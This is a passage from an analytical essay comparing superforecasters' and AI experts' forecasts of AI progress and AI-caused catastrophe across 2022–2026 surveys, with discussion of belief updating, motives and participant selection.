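Superforecasters now expect some AI capabilities sooner than experts do. Their median date for an AI model that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, compared with the experts' 2030. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047, and experts 2050, for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100.

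None of these questions is about catastrophe. Someone can expect AI to matter as much as agriculture did and still think its effects will be very good. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

### Catastrophe forecasts in 2026

The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, did include a question about catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts assuming slow and rapid AI progress. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds their median forecasts without any assumption about progress, along with forecasts from four leading AI models. The 2022 tournament included a similar question.

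| Who forecast an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' forecast fell from 12% in the 2022 tournament to 5% in the 2026 panel, more than halfway towards the superforecasters. The drop may not reflect anyone changing their mind, because the two groups were different people and the questions were worded differently. Only about 30 AI experts answered this question in the tournament, and its experts often had ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously. The 2026 panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy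 researchers.

The Institute's summary of the 2026 survey gives no superforecaster medians for catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the groups has narrowed on that question. It does give forecasts for a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters thought this 70% likely by 2050 and experts 62%, so superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group on this question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the panel's next survey, which was about benefits.

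The figures for slow and rapid progress suggest that the speed of AI progress is a useful crux. Someone with the experts' median views would put the risk by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid, 2% if it is slow and 5% overall. Leaving out moderate progress, learning whether progress was rapid or slow would give this person about 8% of the information that an oracle could, which is as good as the better cruxes from 2023. But the "rapid" scenario is extreme, because it requires AI to match or surpass the best humans at physical as well as mental tasks by 2030.

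Individual estimates still differ widely. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. The AI models' forecasts for a catastrophe by 2050 also varied, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, although one model had matched superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting benchmark in July. Apparently neither forecasting skill nor wide reading is enough for agreement on this question.

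### Do people conditionalize?

Researchers can test premise 1 of the wash-out argument directly. If people conditionalize, then after learning a crux's answer they should give catastrophe the probability they said in advance they would. The crux studies recorded those advance probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to their participants as questions resolve from 2030 onwards, to see whether they update as they expected. Until someone does this, the evidence about premise 1 is indirect.

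Forecasters have repeatedly been surprised in the same direction, which is indirect evidence that they react too little to new information. A person who conditionalizes can't expect their own forecast to rise, so a forecaster who has underestimated AI progress several times in a row should start to correct for it in advance. The panel's upward shift between 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that its members failed to make this correction, since any single period can bring surprising news. But the panel will run for three years, and if the same people keep raising their forecasts from wave to wave, they are probably reacting too little to each piece of evidence.

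Small updates in 2022 and 2023 are easier to defend. Much of what the participants exchanged was argument, which contains no new observations. Bayes' rule assumes that people already know everything that follows from their beliefs, so it doesn't determine how far a newly understood argument should move them. People who have studied AI risk for years have probably already taken most of the objections into account. Nothing that happened during those eight weeks was close to decisive either.

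The sceptics gave the concerned group's judgement very little weight, which is harder to defend. A sceptic at 0.12% who would adopt the concerned group's 20% if that group were right can give at most a 0.6% chance that it is right. Yet many participants in both groups stressed that they weren't claiming to predict distant events with confidence. A sceptic can answer that low probabilities are the right default for unprecedented events, and that the concerned group's opinion adds nothing to arguments the sceptic has already examined and rejected. Aumann's theorem doesn't force the sceptic to give way either, because it assumes a common prior, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* treats as problematic in practical disputes.

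The participants did care about the opinions of people on their own side. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. People may follow their friends and colleagues, or they may infer that something important has happened when people whose judgement they trust change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, and it fits with Bayesian updating. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds, the group can be slow to respond to evidence that each member would have found convincing alone. When the members do change their minds, their opinions count as fewer independent judgements than there are members.

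### Motives and selection

People may also resist evidence because they want to keep their beliefs. The Institute raises this possibility, and one reader of its summary argued that the temptation is stronger for concerned researchers, who are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%. Sceptics have motives too, such as keeping a reputation for not being swayed by dramatic stories. Neither study measured these motives, so their influence on either group remains a guess.

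There is some evidence that strongly held beliefs can change. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which a conversation with an AI system that tailored its evidence to each person's reasons substantially and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which many people had thought almost impossible to correct. However, those conversations could draw on established facts about past events. Nobody has equally solid facts about what AI will do by 2100, so a better-tailored conversation about AI risk might not have the same effect.

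Scientists who work with their opponents report results much like those of the 2023 study. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory, but often came away with a better idea of when each side's theory holds. Failing to converge, as the AI groups did over eight weeks, is therefore not unusual even among people who can test their disputes with experiments.

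How the studies chose participants also affects the results. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about AI are more likely to go to such meetups and to study AI risk, which may partly explain the experts' higher estimates.

The 2023 study chose people because they disagreed strongly. At the end, its two groups' odds still differed by a factor of 208, compared with a factor of about 8 between the tournament's experts and superforecasters on a similar question. The study's groups were small and near the ends of the range of opinion, and most people who have thought about AI risk are probably between them.

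Choosing people with extreme estimates can also narrow the gap between the groups without any discussion. Estimates vary a little from day to day, and people selected when theirs was unusually high or low will tend to give a more moderate one later. This could account for some of the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' small rise. To measure the effect of the discussions, researchers would need a comparison group of sceptical and concerned people who gave estimates twice, eight weeks apart, without talking to the other side in between.
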